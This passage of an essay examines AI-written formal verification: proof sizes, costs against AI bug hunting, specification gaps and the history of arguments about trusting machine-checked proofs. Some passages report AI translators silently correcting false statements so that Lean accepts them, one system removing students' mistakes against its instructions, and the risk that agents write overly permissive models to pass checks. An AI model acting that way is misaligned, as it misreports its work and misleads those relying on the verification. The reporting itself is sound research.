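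| Signal, 2026 | Security properties of one-to-one messaging | 20 person-weeks | About 6.5 million |

### Why the proofs are so long

Line counts for these projects are only a rough guide. Chaudhuri and colleagues give 6.5 million lines for Signal, but the announcement of the same day, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives "over three million". Both can be true, since the smaller number is a minimum. The two may also count different things, for example if only one includes supporting files. For Anthropic's project, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes of a billion lines, more than five times OpenNET's figure.

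Even so, AI-written proofs are much longer than human ones. The human-written proof of seL4 has about 23 lines for each line of code. The AI-written proof of the entry point in cJSON, a small C library that reads JSON, has about 1,600.

A large part of the difference comes from proving things about machine code. OpenNET describes a program with 18,000 RISC-V instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. If a compiler turns one line of C into ten instructions, that is 330 lines of proof per line of C. The proof also has to cover the harness and the parts of the C standard library that are compiled into the program, which a count of cJSON's own source code leaves out.

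The Signal proofs are similar in this respect. They cover 560 kilobytes of code (Antipov 2026, *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*). An AArch64 instruction is four bytes, so this is at most about 140,000 instructions, and the proofs have an average of at least 46 lines per instruction.

AI agents also have less reason than people to be brief. The long, specialized steps in the xv6 proofs are an example.

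In principle, the length of a proof doesn't matter. Langley points out that once the statement is correct, only the proof's existence matters, so no one has to read 6.5 million lines to trust the Signal result. They do have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model on which the proofs rest. That is about three times as long as all of seL4's C code, though other projects could reuse the processor model.

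Langley makes two exceptions: someone has to update the proof when the code changes, and a complicated proof can use vast amounts of memory when the computer checks it. In Langley's limited tests, which included writing a decompression program in Lean, language models avoided the memory problem. But a proof about machine code needs attention after almost every change, as the xv6 project showed, and a project that checks proofs in continuous integration has to pay for the computing time on every run. Longer proofs therefore still require more resources, but mostly machine time.

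### When a proof is worth its price

A company gains by verifying a program if

cost of specification + cost of proof + cost of upkeep < loss that the company itself avoids.

AI has reduced the cost of the proof more than any other cost. Writing the specification can cost almost nothing if a suitable fuzz test already exists, but it was a substantial part of the Signal project. The right-hand side includes only the payer's own losses.

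The encryption library OpenSSL is a good example because so much other software relies on it. Theorem reportedly estimates that verifying it would cost about $220,000, or $14 for each package that depends on it. This implies about 15,700 packages.

It is unclear who would pay for the proof, even at $14 per project. Most packages are free software, often written by volunteers with no budget for this. Collecting the money from 15,700 projects would probably cost more than $14 per project. If only one in ten contributed, each contributor's share would rise to $140, and the projects that paid nothing would benefit just as much.

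OpenSSL's developers are not obvious buyers either, because they give the library away and a failure mainly hurts other people.

A large user might pay alone. Suppose a cloud company expects to lose $100,000 a year through OpenSSL bugs that the proof would rule out, and that keeping the proof up to date costs $30,000 a year. Over five years:

- The company avoids losses of $500,000.
- It pays $220,000 for the proof and $150,000 for upkeep, or $370,000 in total.
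- It gains $130,000, even if every other user of OpenSSL gets the proof for free.

However, the company could also wait and hope that another large user pays first.

It could also spend the money on AI bug hunting. Carlini and colleagues ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview model a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen problems. One was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine over the network. Like the bug in binary search, it depended on an integer overflow. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

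Suppose the cloud company buys a search like this every year for $20,000, and the search prevents half of the losses. Over five years the company spends $100,000 and avoids $250,000 in losses. That is a gain of $150,000, more than it would gain from the proof alone. Adding the proof could then prevent only the other $250,000 of losses and would still cost $370,000, so buying both would make sense only if proofs became cheaper. If AI cut the cost of the proof and its upkeep to a tenth, or $37,000, the company would gain another $213,000 by adding the proof.

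These numbers are invented, apart from Theorem's estimate and the price of the search, and bug hunting may well prevent less than half of the losses. A search also can't show that no bugs are left. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how developers of the Monad blockchain used formal verification to find bugs that frontier models had missed in their trials. Bugs also have to be fixed once they are found, and by April 2026 maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, partly because Anthropic had people check the reports before sending them. But a proof can face the same delay if it first requires changes to the code.

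AI may also raise the losses that a proof can prevent. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a working attack the next morning. If attackers can do the same, bugs that nobody used to find will start to cause losses, and more companies will decide that a proof is worth its price.

The most likely buyers are therefore organizations that would themselves lose a lot from a bug. Monad is one, because nobody can reverse a blockchain payment after a theft. Governments and foundations could pay to verify shared libraries such as OpenSSL, as the Australian government did for seL4. So far, AI companies have paid for the largest projects. They sell the models that write the proofs, which gives them reasons to fund this work that ordinary software companies don't have.

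### Who uses AI-written proofs so far

Keles believes that AI has already made formal verification mainstream. Keles cites a sharp rise in the number of startups, Anthropic's work with Theorem, and interest from the chief executive of the web company Vercel and from lead developers of the coding tools Codex and Cursor. This evidence shows that opinion has shifted, and Kleppmann expected opinion to be the last obstacle, but it doesn't show that formal verification is widely used.

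Installations are slightly better evidence. By June 2026, Lean (2026) had more than 250,000 unique installations in two code editor marketplaces, and more than 9,000 projects on GitHub depended on it. Lean's developers list Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its industrial users. Many of the other users are probably mathematicians or students, and an installation shows only that someone wanted to try Lean, which is the second rung of the ladder of adoption.

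The two largest projects are still mostly on the first. Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose the programs, ran the agents and checked the proofs. The maintainers of the 123 libraries had not asked for the proofs.

Anthropic's bug fixes could reach a higher level of adoption. A fix counts as adopted once a maintainer merges it. The libexpat bug has at least gone through the usual channels, since it has an official vulnerability number and an entry in Debian's security tracker. When Claude had to change a library's code to prove the theorem, the proof applies to the changed version, so users benefit from it only if the maintainers accept the change. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, so those proofs apply to the projects' own code.

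The Signal proofs revealed no new flaws in the code they covered, so the developers had nothing to fix. For the proofs to count as adoption, Signal would have to recheck them regularly and hold back any release that failed the check.

Some developers have used AI-written formal models on their own code, with results that come closer to the fourth rung, where people change code because of what a tool finds. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a Claude model to formalize the company's software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, where the result depends on the order in which parts of a program happen to run. Monad's developers also looked for bugs in their own system.

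AI agents attempting formal verification can find many bugs in other people's code. Andrews and Zhang's agents copied functions from CPython into Lean line by line, tested each copy against the original on at least 50,000 inputs, and tried to prove statements about it. By November 2026 they had covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can crash Python or corrupt its memory when it runs ordinary code.

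In all these cases the immediate benefit was a list of bugs, which a static analyzer also provides. A team can fix the bugs and discard the proof. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, suggest keeping the formal model as a reference for later tests, even if nobody completes the proof. That would be a modest form of adoption, but would require much less upkeep than a proof that has to pass before every release.

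Maintainers who wanted to keep one of Anthropic's proofs would have to build their library for RISC-V with musl, which few of their users run, and have an AI agent repair the proof whenever a change broke it. OSS-Fuzz, by contrast, keeps testing their code at Google's expense. A similar service for proofs would remove most of the work for maintainers, but someone would have to pay for it.

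## Who writes and checks the specification

Anthropic's proofs about fuzz tests started from a ready-made property, that the program doesn't crash. For most other properties, someone has to write a specification, and the proof checker can't verify that the specification is the right one.

Suppose an online shop wants to deliver orders of $50 or more for free. An AI system translates the checkout code into Lean but leaves out the step that subtracts vouchers. It then proves that every basket worth more than $50 ships free, and Lean accepts the proof. Two things have gone wrong:

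- The model doesn't match the code. In the real shop, a $60 basket with a $15 voucher counts as $45, so the customer pays for delivery. This is the model gap.
- The specification doesn't match what the shop wants. It says nothing about a basket worth exactly $50, so a program that charges for delivery in that case would also pass. This is the intent gap.

Tolmach and Klaus warn that both errors can go unnoticed when a language model writes the formal model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the formal model or the specification.

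### Models that don't match the code

One way to narrow the model gap is to keep AI out of the translation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did this by proving theorems about compiled machine code, so they needed only a model of the processor. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating source code by fixed rules. Correcting a mistake in a rule then fixes it for every program, whereas a language model may make a different mistake in each translation. If a language model does the translation, they suggest running its output and the original program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This takes little effort and catches some errors, but it proves nothing about untested inputs.

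For systems that run on many machines, engineers usually want a more abstract model, such as Amazon's models in TLA+. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can write these models. Its eleven systems range from a simple lock in an operating system to Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. The benchmark checks whether the AI's TLA+ model has valid syntax, runs, behaves like the real system, and satisfies properties that the system should always have.

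A model can pass the first two checks without describing the system. When the team asked Claude for a model of Etcd, it produced the one from the appendix of the paper on Raft, the general method Etcd uses to keep its copies in agreement. The model had very little to do with how Etcd itself works.

The team reran the benchmark with newer language models in 2026 and published the results through SIGOPS, a professional association for operating systems researchers. To compare a TLA+ model with the real system, they recorded the system while it ran and split the recording into steps, each consisting of a starting state, an action and a resulting state. They then checked whether the TLA+ model could take each step. The leading language models scored nearly perfectly on syntax, but averaged only about 46% for matching the real system and 41% for the required properties. They did well on simple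 locks but badly on most of the distributed systems.

One of the errors was in Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, a service whose servers vote for a leader. A real ZooKeeper server keeps only the latest vote from each of the other servers. The model also kept the old votes, as many textbook models do, so it could reach states that never occur in ZooKeeper. A proof about such a model might fail even though the real code is correct.

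The average of 46% is a poor guide to what AI agents can do, because it comes from language models without special tools. The same team's agent, Specula, gets full marks on the benchmark. It compares its model with recordings of the real system and corrects the model until they match (Cheng, Su and colleagues, *Specula*, 2026). An agent could cheat by making the model so permissive that it allows any recording, so Specula also checks that the model can't reach states that should be impossible. When it finds a possible bug in the model, it reproduces the bug in the real code before reporting it. It found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems. The team has reported 89 of them so far, and developers have confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

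Recordings cover only what the system did while it was being recorded. In one of the team's runs, one lock operation was never used, so the comparison could not test that part of the model.

### A false conclusion from an impossible premise

Even a perfect model leaves the question of what to prove about it. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give a good example of how a translation into Lean can go wrong. The original statement is a deliberately incorrect step of reasoning:

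If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51.

The correct value is 45, because 3^(x+2) = 3^x × 3^2 = 5 × 9. The premise 3^x = 5 holds when x is about 1.465. But Kimina, a language model specialized in such translations, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the premise, because the powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on.

A statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only if A can hold without B. Here A can never hold, so the statement would be true with any number in place of 51, and Lean is right to accept a proof of it. When Cornish and colleagues gave Kimina the correct version, with 45, it correctly declared x to be a real number.

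The same thing can happen with software. If a specification requires an input that cannot exist, such as an empty basket worth more than $50, every program satisfies it. An AI system can guard against this by also proving that at least one input meets the requirements. That check would have exposed the translation of 3^x = 5, though it wouldn't help if the premise were possible but wrong.

Cornish and colleagues measured how common such errors are. They took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model change each one slightly so that it should be false. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the results. If the prover could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had almost certainly corrected the error without flagging it. All four specialized translators did this often.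 The specialized translators that were better at translating correct steps were also more likely to make such corrections, perhaps because their training rewarded statements that Lean could prove. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less.

Pressure to produce valid Lean can have the same effect. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged that it misrepresented 2% of the correct steps but 18% of the incorrect ones. In one kind of error, a student forgot to transpose a matrix and so multiplied two matrices whose dimensions didn't fit. Lean rejected the translation, and the system revised it until Lean accepted it. The revisions removed the student's mistake, even though the system had been instructed to preserve such mistakes.

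### How often AI gets the statement right

AI systems are now very good at proving statements they are given. In late October 2026, four of them scored 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formally verified mathematical proofs. Writing the statement is a separate skill. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. The study counted a translation as faithful if it compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well-formed, and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed that it had the same meaning as the original. GPT-5.2 was also one of the systems tested, so it helped to judge its own translations.

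| System | Compiled | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback from Lean | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback, search and a drafting tool | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

The third row replaces the often-cited figures of 89.5% and 60.5%, which Tolmach and Klaus also give. Human reviewers examined all 67 of its translations that compiled but failed the faithfulness test, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. One of these concerned the claim that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook assumes that all the matrices have inverses, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions but doesn't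 contain the identity.

With feedback from Lean, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, but the number judged faithful to the original meaning rose only from 45 to 127.

The last two rows probably understate how good the newer models are. GPT-5.2 alone judged their translations, and it rejected 54 that compiled. Two newer models reviewed these rejections and attributed only four to translation errors. Most of the alarms were false, as they are with static analyzers when bugs are rare. But nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the newer models may have seen the textbooks in training.

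A very small mistake can change what a formal statement means. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set (for numbers, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum. In the correct version, there is one point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. If a translator swaps the order of "there is an x" and "for every y", the theorem becomes that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself. Lean accepts both versions, and a prover can prove both.

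Textbook theorems are more precise than most descriptions of software. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing program specifications for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. For each problem, the agent had to specify in Verus which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. The researchers turned these specifications into runnable checks and tried them on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs. Many of these test cases came from contestants who had tried to break each other's programs, so they covered unusual cases.

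The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%, while three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. The faulty specifications left out conditions on the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. For example, a specification for a binary search that must return the first position of a value might omit the requirement that the array be sorted, accept a later position, or reject the answer "not found".

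Some of these failures had little to do with understanding the problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. When checking its own specifications, it also approved 49 of 191 wrong ones. Tests on concrete cases caught all 49. These models are no longer the best available, so the percentages are probably out of date, but concrete tests should still be useful for better models.

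### Why static analyzers rarely need a specification

Developers who used Infer or Coverity didn't have to explain what their programs were for. The makers of the analyzer had already decided that a program shouldn't use a null value or write past the end of an array, and almost everyone agrees. Anthropic's no-crash proofs rely on the same agreement. Other kinds of specification can also serve many programs, or at least spare a company from starting from scratch:

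| What the proof establishes | Who supplies the specification | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program never crashes | Makers of the tool, once for all programs | The shop charges everyone for delivery |
| A driver follows the rules for calling Windows | Microsoft, once for all drivers | A printer driver prints the wrong page |
| A program follows a published data format | Whoever publishes the standard | Anything the standard leaves open, such as speed |
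| A new version behaves like the old one | The old program | The new version repeats the old mistakes |
| A program meets its own functional specification | The organization that wants the program | Anything the specification omits or gets wrong |

Even generic properties involve some choices. Integer overflow is usually a bug, but programs that compute hashes (short fingerprints of data) often rely on it. A database may deliberately stop when it detects damaged data, which a theorem that it always exits normally would rule out. Such exceptions are rare enough for a developer to mark by hand, whereas a functional specification has to state the intended result for every input.

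How much a generic check misses depends on which kinds of errors matter. Zero-knowledge proofs are a useful case because mistakes in them can be very expensive. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic message, not a proof about software. It shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, for example that a person is over 18 without giving a date of birth. A developer writes equations that only an honest calculation should satisfy. If the equations are too weak, an attacker can "prove" something false, which on a blockchain can mean creating money from nothing.

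*ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) tested six automatic tools on 70 real bugs in such programs, without writing any specifications. Together, the tools found 32 of the bugs (46%) when the researchers isolated the faulty code. In the 56 complete projects that still compiled, they found 11 (20%), partly because they often crashed or ran out of time. The tools detected every bug in which the program calculated a value that no equation constrained, but none of the errors in the design of the equations and only one of three cases where the program implemented its specification wrongly.

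### What zero-knowledge developers want from tools

Kolozyan and colleagues also surveyed 48 practitioners, of whom 36 develop or research zero-knowledge systems and 12 audit them. They had contacted 200 people, mostly through personal channels, so the respondents may not be typical. Most already used interactive language models (85% of the developers and 83% of the auditors), but people still did most of the development and security work.

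The respondents gave high priority to formal verification and wanted tools with clear reports and guarantees. They found the more advanced tools useful but laborious to integrate, because these often need a project-specific specification and someone to check the results by hand. They thought current tools were best at handling weak equations and had major gaps in handling errors in a program's meaning.

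In this field, bugs can cost millions, developers understand mathematics and most people already use AI. If project-specific specifications are an obstacle even here, they will probably be a larger one for ordinary business software. Better AI could resolve some of the other complaints, such as the work of integrating the tools.

### How Dafny users write and review specifications

Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, looked more closely at how people work with specifications. Between September 2024 and March 2025, they interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users for about an hour each. All had worked on a Dafny project of more than 500 lines, and their projects included cryptography, file systems and authorization. The researchers recruited them through Dafny's maintainers, personal contacts and other participants, so the sample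 leaves out people who tried Dafny and gave up.

The participants drew their specifications from a combination of documentation, design documents, tests and existing code, because each was incomplete. One participant described turning existing tests into theorems, which means finding a rule that covers all inputs when the tests cover only a few. Two wrote their requirements first in careful English, with words such as MUST and MAY, and used a tool to copy each requirement into the code next to the part that implements it. This worked well but added another document to maintain.

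An example from one participant shows how much a specification can leave open. A function named applyDiscount takes a price and a percentage, and its specification requires only that the result is not negative. Mugnier and colleagues point out a missing condition, essentially that the result must not exceed the price. Adding it still wouldn't settle whether the function should return the size of the discount or the discounted price. For $100 and 20%, the code returns $20, but another programmer might expect $80 from the name, and both results satisfy both conditions.

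The verifier can't report mistakes like this, so the participants relied on tests and code review to catch them. A test that expected $80 would fail. Tests remain useful after a proof succeeds because they give an independent description of what the program should do.

Verification also gave reviewers more to read, since each change required them to check the specification, the implementation and sometimes the code that Dafny generates in another language. Participants with a background in formal methods concentrated on the specification, while those from software engineering concentrated on the code that would run. A team with only one kind of reviewer might therefore miss errors in the part those reviewers focus on less.

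### When nobody has decided what the software should do

Most organizations never write down exactly what their software should do. Meyer (2025) argues in *AI for software engineering* that developing requirements, especially formal ones, is as hard as programming. Companies normally manage with incomplete and slightly wrong requirements because programmers fill in the rest with common sense. In the online shop, perhaps nobody specified whether the $50 limit applies before or after vouchers, so a programmer chose, and the shop can change it if customers complain. This is a sensible way to work when mistakes are easy to correct.

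A better specification language cannot settle the decision either. Fedorin (2026) explains in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program. The voucher question depends on what the shop has promised its customers and what it can afford.

One reply is that AI can recover many of these decisions from material a company already has. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarizes two meetings of researchers and industry practitioners, each with about 30 to 40 people. Formal specifications rarely exist at the start of a project, but AI agents can infer them from documentation, code and bug reports. Developers then judge whether these specifications match what users want. Meyer similarly proposes that AI draft both the program and the specification,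 while people contribute judgment and a proof tool checks at each step that the program and specification agree.

Specula shows that this can work on a complicated system. The database MongoDB largely follows Raft, which requires most servers to have a change in permanent storage before the system reports it as committed. But MongoDB has a faster setting that requires most servers to have the change in memory, not in permanent storage. An agent that applied the textbook rule would report this as a bug. Specula found in the revision history that the developers had chosen the weaker rule deliberately, so it used that rule in its specification. It also has to cite evidence for every property it infers, so a developer can check where the property came from.

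The agent may mistake a bug for a deliberate decision. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this by giving language models incorrect programs along with the requirements. The models wrote a valid specification consistent with the requirements for only about a quarter of these programs. Some of the other specifications would have let a verifier approve the incorrect program. More than half of those copied the program's mistake (82% for GPT-5.5), and the rest were too weak. An agent that infers specifications should therefore also use sources other than the code, as Specula does, and someone should review the cases where the sources disagree.

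Companies that rewrite old software can also use the old program as the specification, and then prove only that the new program gives the same results. This suits changes that make a program faster or move it to another language, and it avoids a discussion about what the program should have done in the first place. A simpler program can also serve as the specification. Mugnier and colleagues give the example of adding two numbers up to a maximum. The specification adds them with unlimited integers and returns the sum or the maximum, whichever is smaller. The real code uses 64-bit integers and compares the numbers with the maximum first, so it never calculates a sum that is too large.

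The new program will also reproduce the old one's bugs, unless someone lists the exceptions. If Java's developers had required their repaired binary search to match the old one on every array, the proof would have failed on exactly the large arrays that the repair was for. They could at least have learned from that failure where the two versions differ, and approved the difference.

The third reply is that people can review a short specification instead of long code. One participant in Mugnier and colleagues' study stated the main properties of a system in half a page. But this works only if the specification is much simpler than the program. Another participant warned that if the two look alike, a bug is as likely in one as in the other. Even in a short specification, a mistake can be easy to miss, as in the one-line statement about 3^x = 5.

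AI may help most by turning a specification into questions about particular cases. It could write two plausible specifications for the shop, search for a basket for which they give different results, and ask the manager: "A customer has a $60 basket and a $15 voucher. Is delivery free?" The manager can answer without reading Lean, and the answer can become a permanent test. A failing input has the same advantage over an unexplained warning.

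However, a large program could raise thousands of such questions, and someone with the authority to answer them has to find the time. Participants in Roychoudhury and colleagues' meetings had noticed that developers increasingly accept AI-written code with little scrutiny. Developers may well approve AI-written specifications with as little scrutiny.

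## Why people trust or distrust a machine-checked proof

### The argument of 1979

Even when the specification is right and the proof checker accepts the proof, people still have to believe the result. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs about programs could not make anyone more confident in the programs.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argues that a proof is only one step toward mathematicians believing a theorem. A mathematician explains the proof to colleagues, who look for mistakes. If they find it plausible, it goes to referees and then to readers, and other mathematicians restate it, generalize it and use it in their own work. Mistakes are usually found this way too. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In topology,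 an American and a Japanese group reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. The American result gained support only when a third group's proof agreed with it.

De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody would explain a program proof to a colleague or borrow an idea from it, because such proofs are long and dull and each concerns only one program. In their view, people would have to believe these proofs "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

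De Millo and colleagues also objected that requirements start out informal and are often messy. The payroll of the French national railroad, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates. They argued that a change to a single line might require a completely new proof, and they doubted that anyone could build an automatic verifier. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED", and predicted that the message would never appear. Their imaginary proof has about 67 lines per line of code, compared with about 1,600 in Anthropic's proof about cJSON.

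### The replies

*Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, 1979) contains several pages of readers' letters responding to an article, many of them enthusiastic. A manager of business computing wrote that the article explained why there was no point in looking for proofs of the company's programs.

Leslie Lamport disagreed, arguing that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, whatever the community thinks of it. W. D. Maurer pointed out that programmers trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce, and he hoped that programmers would come to trust verifiers in the same way. Kleppmann used the same comparison 46 years later. It answers the complaint about dullness, because software can check a proof however tedious it is to read.

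Maurer also denied that program proofs are too dull to share, and gave an example. A short program sorts 100 numbers by comparing neighbors and swapping those in the wrong order. Its position in the list, I, moves forward and backward, so it isn't obvious that the program ever finishes. Maurer was driving home from a colleague's office when the answer came: count U, the number of all pairs that are in the wrong order, not just neighbors. The quantity 2U − I + 99 is never negative, and it falls on every pass:

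- If the program makes no swap, I rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 1.
- If it makes a swap and steps back, U and I both fall by 1, so the quantity again falls by 1.
- If it makes a swap at the start of the list, it can't step back. U falls by 1 and I rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 3.

A whole number that never drops below zero can't keep falling forever, so the program finishes. Maurer drove back to tell the colleague.

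De Millo and colleagues replied that this story supported their case. They argued that a sorting program is short and interesting enough to think about on the highway, but a report-generating program in a company's accounting system is not. They also wrote that there was no objective evidence that proofs were as good as informal testing at raising confidence or finding errors. That was a fair point in 1979, when nobody had yet verified a sizable working system.

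### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer, in *Program verification* (1988), agreed with De Millo and colleagues in rejecting verification but thought their reason was wrong. He accepted that one can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure. But he argued that a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and we know about physical processes only from experience, so a proof can't guarantee what the computer will do.

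Fetzer was criticizing a view that people actually held. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes Tony Hoare's claim that all consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. Binary search is a counterexample, because its text doesn't show how many bits the machine gives an integer. A proof can model the machine's integers, but it still assumes that the memory chip works.

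Barwise, writing in 1989, replied that the same is true of all applied mathematics. An engineer's equations describe an idealized bridge, and they are useful because experience shows that real bridges behave much like it. Models of computers are better than most, since people design computers and understand them fairly well. But Barwise warned that verifiers tend to forget the difference between the model and the machine, and so claim more than they have proved.

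Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing altogether. According to Paulson, the developers of the seL4 kernel still test code that the proof takes for granted, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and how the kernel works with other software. They even test verified functions, to confirm that these do what people expected and not only what the specification demands.

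### Where testers found bugs in verified systems

The objective evidence that De Millo and colleagues asked for now exists, although there isn't much of it. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known test. Its tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. Several compilers translate the same program, and if the translated programs print different results, at least one compiler is wrong. The difficult part is generating programs that have only one correct result. Csmith has to avoid all 191 kinds of behavior that the C standard leaves undefined, such as signed integer overflow, because two correct compilers may handle them differently.

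The team reported more than 325 bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a simple comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255.

CompCert also produced wrong code, but Yang and colleagues traced these bugs to parts of the compiler that had no proof. In the middle part, which has one, they found none of the errors they had found in the same part of every other compiler. According to a passage from their paper quoted in Lipton's *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), by early 2011 CompCert's development version was the only compiler for which Csmith could not find wrong code, despite about six years of processor time. CompCert is simpler than GCC, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

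According to a comment below Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, Csmith found several missing cases after a later version of CompCert added a larger integer type. In these cases the compiler stopped with an internal error, which is a nuisance for users but doesn't produce a wrong program.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Most of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects these systems to the network and the disk, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools.

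The same pattern has now appeared in a program that AI agents wrote and verified. In April 2026 kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, reported a test of lean-zip, the compression program. The author removed the theorems and the documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing would not know that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, or 105 million runs in total. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs:

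- The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives believes whatever file size the archive states. A 156-byte archive that claims to contain several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program, reserved too little memory for very large requests. It adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If the request is 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and lets the program write past the end of them.

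The error in the runtime was the same kind of overflow as the one in binary search, and it was in the trusted base of every compiled Lean program. Lean's developers fixed it within days. According to Lean's release notes (2026), such a request now causes an out-of-memory error, and similar calculations also have checks.

| Tested system | Proved part | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2011 | No wrong code found | Wrong code from unproved parts |
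| Three distributed systems, 2017 | No errors found in the protocols | 16 bugs |
| lean-zip, 2026 | No memory errors in 105 million runs | A crash in the archive reader and an overflow in Lean's runtime |

These are only a few systems, and random tests mostly detect crashes and contradictions. They would rarely reveal that a specification describes the wrong behavior. But if proofs were worthless, the tests should have found bugs in both the verified and the unverified code.

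### What is left of the 1979 argument

De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would read the proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) makes not reading them a rule. Hickey directed AI agents that produced a compiler, a small operating program and the design of a processor in five weeks, and no human reviewed any of the proofs. The agents logged errors in designs, measurements and theorem statements, and the log's numbering reached 256 in two weeks. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record in that time, because Lean's kernel would have rejected it.

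"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" was wrong to conclude that an unread proof is worthless, as CompCert shows. The "VERIFIED" message it described does appear, and Anthropic's agents obtained the equivalent for 239 entry points. The paper's objection about changes was half right, since a small edit can break a large proof, but repairing the proof now takes mostly machine time.

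The objection about informal requirements is still as strong as it was. Maurer conceded it at the time, writing that one can prove that a program meets its specification but not that the specification is what users want. In *A Polemical Overreach*, Lipton (2019) had mixed feelings about the article but again asked who proves that the specification is correct.

Lipton also still held that a good proof should explain why something is true. The 6.5 million lines about Signal explain very little. This doesn't harm Signal's users, but it might harm developers who have to change the code, because someone who understands why a program works can often see which changes are safe.

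I think the social process has moved. People study the proof checker, the shared libraries and the statements of important theorems rather than each program proof. Thousands of proofs depend on the same checker, so many people care about mistakes in it. A recent incident with Lean illustrates this.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted prover

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean accepted. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean can evaluate an expression in two ways. It can apply the logical definitions step by step, or compile the expression and run it as machine code, which is faster. The two methods disagreed for one function that extracts part of a text. If the starting position was extremely large, the definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code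 gave the whole text. The proof used both results to conclude that an empty text equals a nonempty one, which is a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

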